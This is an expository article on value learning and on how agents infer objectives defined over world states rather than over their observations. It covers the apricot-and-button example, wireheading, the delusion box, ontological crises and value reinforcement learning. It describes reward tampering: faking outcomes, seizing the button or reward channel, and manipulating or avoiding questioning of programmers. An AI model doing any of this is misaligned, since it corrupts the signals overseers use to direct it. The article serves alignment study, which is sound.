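# Inferring an Objective over World States from Observations

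## Objectives about the world, learned from observations

An objective function, also called a utility function or reward function, gives each state of the world a number for how good that state is. Engineers can seldom write one down for a complex task, so they often have an artificial agent infer it from evidence: a reward signal, examples of what people do, or people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. The agent receives this evidence through its inputs, but the objective concerns the world behind those inputs. Many functions usually fit the same evidence, and some of them depend only on the inputs, whatever the state of the world. AI research on how to infer the intended function goes by the names value learning, reward learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

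### The agent and the hidden state

The common model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it from operations research and introduced it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The model has these parts:

- a set of world states, where a state is the condition of the environment at a moment, including whatever the agent cannot sense;
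- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations, which are what reaches the agent through its inputs;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. An observation depends on the state but is not the same thing. For example, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to the office robot.

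Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief b, a probability for each state, and revises it after every step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts on one of those three, with probability 1/3 for each. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the end of the row blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. If the agent steps east and does not see the goal, the first square has probability 0.10, and the second and fourth have 0.45 each. If it steps east again and still does not see the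 goal, the fourth square has probability 0.736. The agent's belief changed between the two steps, even though the observation was the same, because the belief also depends on earlier actions and observations.

Reward in this model is a function of the state, so the agent can plan without receiving any rewards, by using its beliefs to calculate the expected value of each action. But Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of the world and of the reward. An agent without the reward function must use its observations to infer both the current state and what it is supposed to bring about.

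### The apricot and the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty in *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment. In his example, designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera pointed at the room and a reward signal from a person who presses a button when they see an apricot on the plate.

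An objective over observations would give a high number to the input "reward reads 1". An objective over states would give it to "there is an apricot on the plate". While the person sees correctly and the button works, an agent that pursues either one will put out apricots. Yudkowsky lists four ways in which the two can come apart:

- The agent makes cheap fake apricots that fool the person.
- The agent gains control of the physical button.
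- The agent changes the relation between the button and the input that a press produces.
- The agent gains control of the reward input itself.

All four produce reward without fruit. The opposite error occurs when the person overlooks a real apricot. It also distinguishes the button from the apricot, but the agent can't exploit it.

A weak agent has none of these options, so the trouble can stay hidden throughout training. Yudkowsky sketches a toy problem with this structure. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ stands for the apricot. In the first phase, the designers clip the agent's actions to a narrow range where only the first few variables can change and the reward equals E₁ exactly. In the second phase, the range widens and the agent can change the remaining variables too. Some settings of those variables yield reward while E₁ is zero, and they are easier to achieve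 than making apricots. Yudkowsky predicts, without an experiment, that current training methods would produce an agent that makes apricots in the first phase and switches to the easier source of reward in the second.

A capable agent could also game an objective defined over the camera picture, even though the picture carries far more detail than a button, by putting a television screen in front of the camera. It could do the same with any other sensor whose input it can fake.

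Objectives over observations have a second weakness, unrelated to tampering. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, note that two histories can end in the same observation but support different beliefs about the state. Suppose two agents see the same camera picture of a fruit on a plate. One took the fruit from a grocer's crate and is 95 per cent sure that it is a real apricot, while the other moulded it from wax and puts the chance at 5 per cent. An objective over states, averaged over the agent's belief, gives 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, but a function of the current picture must give the same number in both. Zolnouri and Cayci are concerned with conversational systems, where the observations are text and clicks and the hidden state includes what the user believes and intends. The agent computes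 its beliefs from a learned model of the world, however, so errors in that model carry over into the reward it estimates.

### Four functions that fit

Let A be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not, and let B be 1 if the button is down and 0 if not. The state is the pair (A, B). Suppose the agent can see both, which makes its task easier. In training, it has seen only (0,0), with reward 0, and (1,1), with reward 1.

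There are 2⁴ = 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four states. The training data determine the values for two states, so 2² = 4 functions remain.

| Candidate | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0): apricot, no press | (0,1): press, no apricot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

They differ only on the two states the agent has never seen. Assigning probabilities to the candidates does not settle which one is right. The prior is the probability the agent gives each candidate before it sees the data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies this rule to objective functions.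 The probability of the observed reward under a candidate is 1 if the candidate assigns that reward to the state, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.05 to each of the other fourteen functions. The data eliminate twelve functions, and the four that remain have a total probability of 0.4. After rescaling, A has 0.5, B has 0.25, and "A and B" and "A or B" have 0.125 each. A is still twice as probable as B, and more examples of the same two states would not change that ratio. The data underdetermine the objective, and here the preference for A over B comes entirely from the prior.

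Showing the agent the missing states makes things worse if it assumes the button's reward is always correct. In (0,1) the button is down, so the agent receives 1, which eliminates A and "A and B". In (1,0) it receives 0, which eliminates "A or B". This leaves only B, which is the wrong objective. For the agent to favour A, somebody has to supply evidence about those states from a source other than the button, or the agent has to allow for the possibility that the button's reward is sometimes wrong.

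Two variables are also very few, since the chain from the fruit to the agent has five: the apricot, the person's belief that there is an apricot, the button, the signal in the wire and the agent's input. If all five agree throughout training, the agent has seen only 2 of 32 possible states, and 2³⁰ (about a billion) functions that assign each state a zero or a one fit what it has seen. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers what an agent might pursue after training with a button that it can see people press. He expects it to value the press, because the press is conspicuous and comes right before every reward. But he cannot say whether it would value people pressing the button, a robot pressing it, or a larger number of buttons, because that depends on how a learned function extends to situations unlike those in training.

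This ambiguity need not matter in practice. All four candidates in the table give (1,1) the top value, so an agent that can easily put out an apricot and get the button pressed will do both, whichever candidate it holds. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible function leads to the same outcome. In the apricot case, the ambiguity matters once the button is easier to get at than the fruit.

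### Signals, behaviour and comparisons

The button supplies a reward signal, a number that the agent receives as evidence of how well it has done. The other main kinds of data are behaviour and comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour. The agent watches someone perform the task and looks for a function that would make those actions sensible. Comparisons come from a person who sees two courses of action and picks the better one.

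Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring these under one scheme, along with less obvious evidence such as a person pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. In each case the person chooses from a set of options, and the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. For a comparison between options with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability of choosing the first is

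exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The agent puts this probability into Bayes' rule and revises its prior over reward functions.

In the plate example, suppose a person compares (1,1) with (0,0) and prefers (1,1). With β = 1, each of the four surviving candidates gives that choice a probability of 0.73, so their relative probabilities do not change. The other twelve gradually become less likely instead of being ruled out at once. Those that value the two states equally give the choice a probability of 0.5, and those that value (0,0) more give it 0.27. Switching to comparisons does not help distinguish the four surviving candidates, because the person compared the same two states as before.

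According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to a potential. A potential assigns a number to each state, and these numbers can be used to adjust the rewards without changing the expert's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of a given kind narrows the objective only to a set of functions.

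Some members of the set may be degenerate solutions, which fit the data but are useless or perverse as objectives. The standard example is a reward of zero everywhere. If the agent assumes that a demonstrator acted perfectly, it looks for reward functions under which the demonstrated path is at least as good as every other path. The zero function always qualifies, because all paths tie. The rewards in the apricot example rule out the zero function but not B, which is also degenerate for anyone who wanted an apricot.

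An agent that pursues B and can reach the button has an incentive to wirehead, which means obtaining reward by controlling the signal or its source instead of achieving the state that the signal was meant to indicate. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and that is capable enough to alter its sensors so that they always indicate a win. The word comes from science fiction and draws on experiments in which rats sent current into their own brains. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) first reported these experiments. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) later described rats that pressed a pedal for the current as often as 7,000 times an hour and endured more painful shocks to the feet for it than hungry rats did for food.

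*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes wireheading from farming, another way of exploiting a reward. A farming agent repeats a real event that the designer was unwise to reward, without tampering with the reward channel. For example, it might drop a key and pick it up again, over and over, because each pick-up is rewarded.

### Theory, experiment and observation

Theorems are one of three kinds of evidence about which objective an agent will acquire. They show which objectives a given kind of data can distinguish under stated assumptions, regardless of the amount of data or the learner's ability. They do not predict which of the remaining candidates a particular neural network will learn.

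That requires experiments, in which the researcher builds the world, knows its true state and can open or close the route to the signal. Metoyer trained agents in a small grid world to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for relieving simulated needs. When the agents also had an action that reset those needs, they learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer also calculated that, on every one of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal earned more total reward than any episode that failed to reach it. The reward function therefore favoured solving the task, but training rarely produced agents that did so. The calculation was needed to show this, because the agents could also have failed if resetting had earned more reward than solving the task. The experiment doesn't establish how far the result carries over to much larger systems.

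Observers of deployed systems can study the agents that people actually use, but they have little control over what those agents learned from or which situations they meet. Behavior that fits the objective "do the task" often fits "get a high score" equally well. The observer then has the same problem as the agent with the button, and learns most from situations where doing the task and getting a high score require different actions.

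## Agents that value a signal and agents that value a state

An agent whose objective concerns only its own observations can satisfy it by changing the world or by changing the observations directly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which an ideally intelligent agent would do. They chose an ideal agent so that its behaviour would reflect its objective rather than a lack of skill.

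### AIXI and the delusion box

Their agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal learner. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations as output. Before it sees anything, it gives every possible program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. Each observation then eliminates the programs that would have produced something else. The agent looks ahead over possible sequences of actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected utility across the remaining programs. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it to study the limits of agents that a computer could run.

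Ring and Orseau define the value of a history h, and of taking action a after it, as

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here ρ(o | ha) is the agent's probability for the next observation, u(h) is the utility of the history so far, and w is a weight that depends on how far in the future that utility is. A history consists of actions and observations. These equations don't include world states, so a state can affect the agent's utility only through what the agent observes.

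The delusion box sits between the world and the agent. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. The box stands for any way an agent can alter its inputs, such as seizing the reward input in the apricot example. The agent does not know at first that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box whatever probability the argument needs.

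### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that number. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the reward it expects if the box exists but it does not use it. Trying the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Not trying is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

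P > Pr + 1 − P

P(2 − r) > 1

P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If r is 0.9, it rises to about 0.91, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain. The agent may switch to using the box at a lower P, since the derivation makes every assumption in favour of not using it. For example, if the ordinary reward is 0.5 whether or not there is a box, trying the box gives a higher expected reward as soon as P exceeds 0.5.

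The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern in the observations, not as a state of the world. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success has length m, and reaching the goal without the box takes n actions. The agent uses the box if P, the probability it assigns to the box existing, exceeds 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ. With m = 3 and n = 10, that threshold is 1/128, so the agent would try the box even if it thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the box existed.

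The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Such an agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it settles on the right program q, where ρ(q) is the prior of q. The worlds that contain a box together have a higher prior than the one true world, so the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than it would learning everything else. Once it believes there is a box, it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, which replaces its observations of the world.

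The knowledge-seeking agent is nearly the reverse. Its utility is −ρ(h), which is higher when its history was less probable, so it looks for observations that eliminate as many candidate worlds as possible. The box's output eliminates very few, because the agent wrote the program that produces it. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its environment, will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to approach the same behaviour. Their argument assumes that the agent can predict what the box will show. It would not cover a box that could generate random observations, which would offer an endless supply of improbable histories.

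Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The inequality for the reinforcement learner is easy to check by hand. The argument for the knowledge seeker is looser, and their proposal that such an agent may suit artificial general intelligence best depends on it.

They also ask what happens when an agent with a delusion box can be damaged. In one simplified case, the environment can replace the reinforcement learner's program with a "simpleton" that makes the box output zeros. The agent gets full reward exactly as long as its code is intact, so its best policy is that of an agent that aims only to survive. Because it overwrites only the reward, it can still observe the world and use what it sees to avoid threats. The prediction seeker must overwrite everything it sees to make its predictions come true,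 so it cannot see what might modify it.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents related to AIXI, includes a small grid world with a version of this choice. One tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. This is more than the agent could earn from ordinary rewards in that world.

### Utility computed from a model

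A knowledge-seeking agent is of little use to someone who wants a room heated. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed a remedy that would work for many purposes. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the model instead of directly from the observations. Hibbard also noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments about the first three agents are not complete proofs, but accepted the problem and set out to avoid it.

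Suppose an agent has to keep a room warm, and its thermometer readings pass through a delusion box. According to its model, the room will be warm with probability 0.9 if the agent runs the heater, and 0.3 if it leaves the heater off and programs the box to report warmth. An objective over readings scores running the heater at 0.9 and programming the box at 1. An objective over the modelled state of the room scores them at 0.9 and 0.3, because the model accounts for the box producing the readings. Doing both would not help either, since the agent would not notice if the heater broke.

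Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, uses himself as an example of the same reasoning. He predicts from his model of the world that if he became addicted to methamphetamine, he would stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife. He judges that future by his present values, which include both, so he decides against the drug. One person's introspection is weak evidence, though. Many people become addicted despite knowing what addiction would do to them, so a good model of the world does not seem to be the only thing that drives human behaviour.

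The same reasoning applies to changes in the utility function itself. Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent evaluates such a change with its current function. It predicts that pursuing something else would achieve less of what that function rewards, so it leaves the function alone. But he adds that an agent that seeks human approval might drug people to make them approve. Approval is a state of the world outside the agent's inputs, and a model-based agent could value approval itself rather than a signal of it. Defining the objective over states instead of observations does not help if the designers choose the wrong state.

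Making an agent value a state is also difficult, because the agent learns its model only after the designers have built it. They cannot write "utility is 1 when variable 4,071 is above 20" if they do not know what variable 4,071 will stand for. Hibbard concludes that the utility function must begin as a specification, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. For the heated room, the specification might describe something that makes mercury expand and ice melt. This assumes that the environment contains such a thing, so Hibbard accepts that his method will fail in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world. A value learner would have to infer the utility function from evidence, but it would still need a set of states on which to define that function.

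The method also requires an accurate model. Hibbard considers this reasonable, because an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This argument addresses errors in the model, but two accurate models can still divide the world into different states. If an agent replaces a good model with a better one, its objective may refer to things the new model does not contain.

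### When the model changes

De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the model an agent uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its old objective may not be well defined. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to maintain a certain temperature in a region of space, and its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear in the model at all.

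AIXI avoids this problem because its utility depends only on its observations, and the set of possible observations stays the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the agent may try to manipulate its reward signal. To carry a utility function U from an old model to a new one, he instead constructs a map φ that gives, for every state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

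De Blanc chooses φ, and a second map in the opposite direction, so that the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He calculates each mismatch with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, adds the mismatches up, and uses a computer to search for the maps with the smallest total.

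De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search, the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal, and the utilities the same map would give an agent that wanted to stand in the third cell.

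| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the right-hand end is what most people would expect. The bottom row is more concerning because the middle cell gets about half the value of the target, although nobody decided that standing there was half as good. That value comes from how well the two models fit together, which need not have anything to do with what the designers wanted.

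De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He suggests that programmers could translate the function into a family of possible models before they turn the agent on. The agent would then always have an objective, but the programmers would still have to foresee that family of models.

### What a person's concepts refer to

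De Blanc's agent has to translate between two models of its own. If the objective comes from a person, the agent has to translate from the person's model, which it cannot inspect. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to aligning AI with human values. People mostly value latent variables, which they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and the happiness of other people. They care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates.

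To show why the difference matters, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of the worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. The person ranks a world lower if a picture shows a news report of mass graves, but otherwise does not notice the genocide. The AI may then learn that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

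To serve a person's real values, whatever the person happens to notice, an AI has to know what those values refer to in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will plan with false beliefs, but the AI's own better model may not contain the variable that the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

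More data on behaviour would not settle this, even for a perfectly rational person. People act on their estimates of the latent variables, so their behaviour gives no evidence of how they would want an AI to treat errors in those estimates. It also doesn't show how much they value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that an advanced AI would understand well what people mean by their words. Wentworth agreed that it might, but answered that its designers would still have to connect its objective to that understanding. An AI that had learned to maximise presses of a button could know exactly what someone meant by a fusion generator and still deliver one with side effects that the person would notice only after pressing the button. Abram Demski, another theorist of AI alignment, doubts that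 anyone needs a general rule for matching one model to another, because he thinks the right response when a valued thing turns out not to exist depends on the person's preferences. People have revised their concepts before, and an AI could learn which ways of revising them they endorse. This seems the better approach to ghosts, where there is nothing to match. A general rule looks more promising for trees, since even an alien with a very different model could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one.

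Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned that observation into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the parts, so once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers can also be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

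For one direction of the proof, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially explains its own connection with X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well. For the other direction, if each part alone determines Alice's variable, the two parts share that information. Bob's variable explains everything they share, so it must contain that information too. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions do.

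Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal when it learns quantum physics, provided that its new model makes the same predictions about those chunks and explains their connection. Many things that people value fit the conditions less well. A stranger's private feelings may leave evidence in only one place, in which case the second condition fails. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables meeting both conditions do not always exist, and that agents still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

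### Rewards that the agent cannot see

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) avoids translation by changing what the reward function applies to. Kosoy starts with an agent that values something it does not perceive, like a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa and never sees the result. She shows with a small example that an agent may be unable to learn anything useful if its reward is simply a function of hidden states.

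The agent in the example begins in a state worth ½ and has two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent considers each action equally likely to be the better one. It receives the same observation whatever happens. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, the agent can expect a total of ½ · 1/(1 − γ), whereas an agent that knew the right action would get ½ + γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, these are 5 and 9.5. The difference, 4.5, is the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy by the true objective, and more experience does not reduce it.

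The agent could treat its own expectation of the hidden reward as the reward. Kosoy proves that this doesn't change its expected utility. However, it hides the failure, because the expected reward is ½ at every step, so every policy looks equally good and the calculated regret is zero.

Kosoy instead defines states by their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" consists of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. Two situations with the same probabilities are the same state, so they must have the same reward. The reward function must also be continuous and give a random mixture of two states the average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end eventually and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where it began.

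The agent need not run the experiment all the time, and sometimes it should not. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips from scrap metal inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. The agent can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. It should look occasionally while it learns which levers work, then keep the shutter closed, even though it can't see the paperclips it makes.

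The definition also handles a delusion box that can be switched off. A warm room and a cold room behind such a box are different instrumental states because switching it off would lead to different readings. They can therefore have different rewards even while the readings are identical. If the agent destroyed its thermometer and had no other way to find out the temperature, the two rooms would become the same instrumental state.

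The agent's own destruction causes the same difficulty. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after that, a future in which the person lives and one in which the person dies are the same instrumental state, so the function cannot rank the sacrifice that saves the person higher. Within its assumptions, the theory does guarantee that an agent's average regret approaches zero as γ approaches 1 if the agent observes a label for each state but does not know how much each is worth, if the experiments it needs are short enough on average, and if no mistake is irreversible. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight sees the colours but has to learn which metal is heavier. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, by Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, also studies agents that cannot always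 observe their rewards, but in a framework closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Because Kosoy's functions depend only on actions and observations, they apply to any model the agent might adopt, and de Blanc's crisis does not arise. But designers still have to specify the function. They would most naturally define it first on the states of one familiar model, such as a room with a temperature, and then extend it to every other instrumental state. There are usually many ways to extend it. Kosoy suggests preferring the extension with the shortest description, but leaves open whether that is the one the designers intended.

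## Learning the objective from a reward the agent can change

A designer who cannot write down an objective over states can instead specify how the agent should learn one. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described such an agent, a value learner. It holds a pool of possible utility functions and weights them by its history of actions and observations. The value of an action a is

v(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

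Here h is a complete history that could follow the action, and P(u | h) is the probability the agent would give to utility function u after that history. The agent judges each possible future by what it would then believe about its objective. This gives it a reason to learn but also lets it steer what it learns, because its actions are part of the history that determines P(u | h).

### Cake or death

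Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows both effects with an example borrowed from a comedy sketch. An agent assigns equal probability to two possible objectives, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If the first objective is correct, each cake is worth one point, and if the second is correct, each death is worth one point. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer, whose answer will settle which objective is correct.

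If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it judged the results of asking by its present beliefs, baking one cake after one answer would be worth 0.5 points and causing three deaths after the other would be worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it would not ask. Under Dewey's rule, the cake counts as 1 point and the deaths as 3, because the agent would know by then which function was correct. The average is 2, so it asks. In a related result, *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, an agent that refines its values before acting does at least as well in expectation as one that does not.

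Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its weights stay at 0.5 each and three deaths are still worth 1.5. So it avoids the question and kills three people, even though it knows what the answer would be. If it could bake three cakes or cause only one death, the same agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to get the answer. Armstrong lists ways a capable agent might get the answers that suit it, such as asking people when they are tired, using leading questions, threatening them or taking over the communication channel.

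His remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever action the agent considers, the probability it expects to assign to each utility function afterwards must equal the probability it assigns now. The agent that knew the answer broke this rule, since it assigned cake a probability of 0.5 and expected to assign it 1 after asking. An agent that followed the rule would have moved to 1 as soon as it knew what the programmer would say. It could still learn from answers it had not foreseen.

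However, the rule still lets an agent avoid learning about its objective. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out whether cake or death is easier before it acts. It expects 1.5 points, because it will choose whichever is easier. A reliable person is about to tell it that the right thing is the harder one. Hearing this would cut its expected score to 1, so it avoids the conversation. The rule doesn't prevent this, because the statement treats cake and death alike and leaves the probability of each at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on any fact, such as "deaths are easier". He does not know how to design an agent that satisfies this stronger rule, and he suspects it may be too strict to be useful.

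As an alternative, he proposes making the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from function u to function v, its score becomes v − E(v) + E(u), where E(v) is what it expects to achieve under v and E(u) is what it would have expected without the switch. If E(v) is 10 and E(u) is 3, the expected score after the switch is 10 − 10 + 3 = 3, the same as before, so the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. But until the switch, it would also give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

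### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter apply conservation of expected ethics to an agent that learns its objective from a reward signal. They call the method value reinforcement learning. In their model, the agent takes one action and receives one reward. The model has these parts:

- the state s that results from the action;
- the true utility function u*, which the agent doesn't know;
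- the inner reward ř = u*(s), issued by a person or program that sees the state;
- the delusion function dₛ, a part of the state that describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent;
- the observed reward r = dₛ(ř), the only one the agent receives.

dₛ leaves the inner reward unchanged if the sensor works, but changes every inner reward to 1 if the agent has set its sensor to always read 1.

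The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B contains its predictions, where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in s. C contains its beliefs about the objective, where C(u) is the prior probability of utility function u, and C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the value r. In the deluded state above, B(1 | s) is 1 because the agent knows what the sensor will read, while C(1 | s) depends on how good it thinks the state is.

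After receiving a reward, the agent uses Bayes' rule to eliminate the functions that give state s a different value, as in the apricot example. It cannot see the inner reward, so it relies on the observed one. With C(u | s, r) as the posterior, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · Σᵤ C(u | s, r) · u(s)

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that simply maximises V behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. The proof takes one step. Every function that survives the update gives state s the value r, so their average value is also r. The last sum in the formula is therefore r, which leaves

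V(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

This is the expected observed reward. The agent learns about utility functions, but it still chooses the action it expects to produce the highest observed reward.

The agent may even steer itself towards a function that it considers unlikely. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose. The true function, with a prior of 2/3, gives the neutral position a value of 0 and a loss −1. Another function, with a prior of 1/3, gives the neutral position 0 and a loss 1. The agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1. Only the second function gives a loss the value 1, so the probability of that function rises to 1 and the agent counts the loss as a success.

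Their solution is to restrict the agent's choice of actions. It may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s to which the action might lead. In words, the rewards it predicts must be exactly those it would predict from its beliefs about the objective. The theorem is that this constraint removes the incentive to wirehead. Under any permitted action, the average posterior probability of a function u is

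Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σᵣ C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u)

The first step uses the constraint. The second holds because C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) is the joint probability of u and r, and adding it up over all rewards gives the probability of u. Substituting this into V gives

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent chooses among permitted actions by how good it expects the resulting states to be, as a utility agent like Hibbard's would. The observed reward no longer appears in this calculation.

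For example, suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the agent can choose between two states. In the honest state, the sensor works, and the functions that assign this state a value of 1 have a total prior probability of 0.8. In the deluded state, the sensor always reads 1, but the functions that assign this state a value of 1 have a total prior probability of only 0.5.

| | Honest state | Deluded state |
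| --- | --- | --- |
| B(r = 1) | 0.8 | 1 |
| C(r = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value to the unconstrained agent | 0.8 | 1 |
| Expected utility under the prior | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Does the constraint permit it? | Yes | No |

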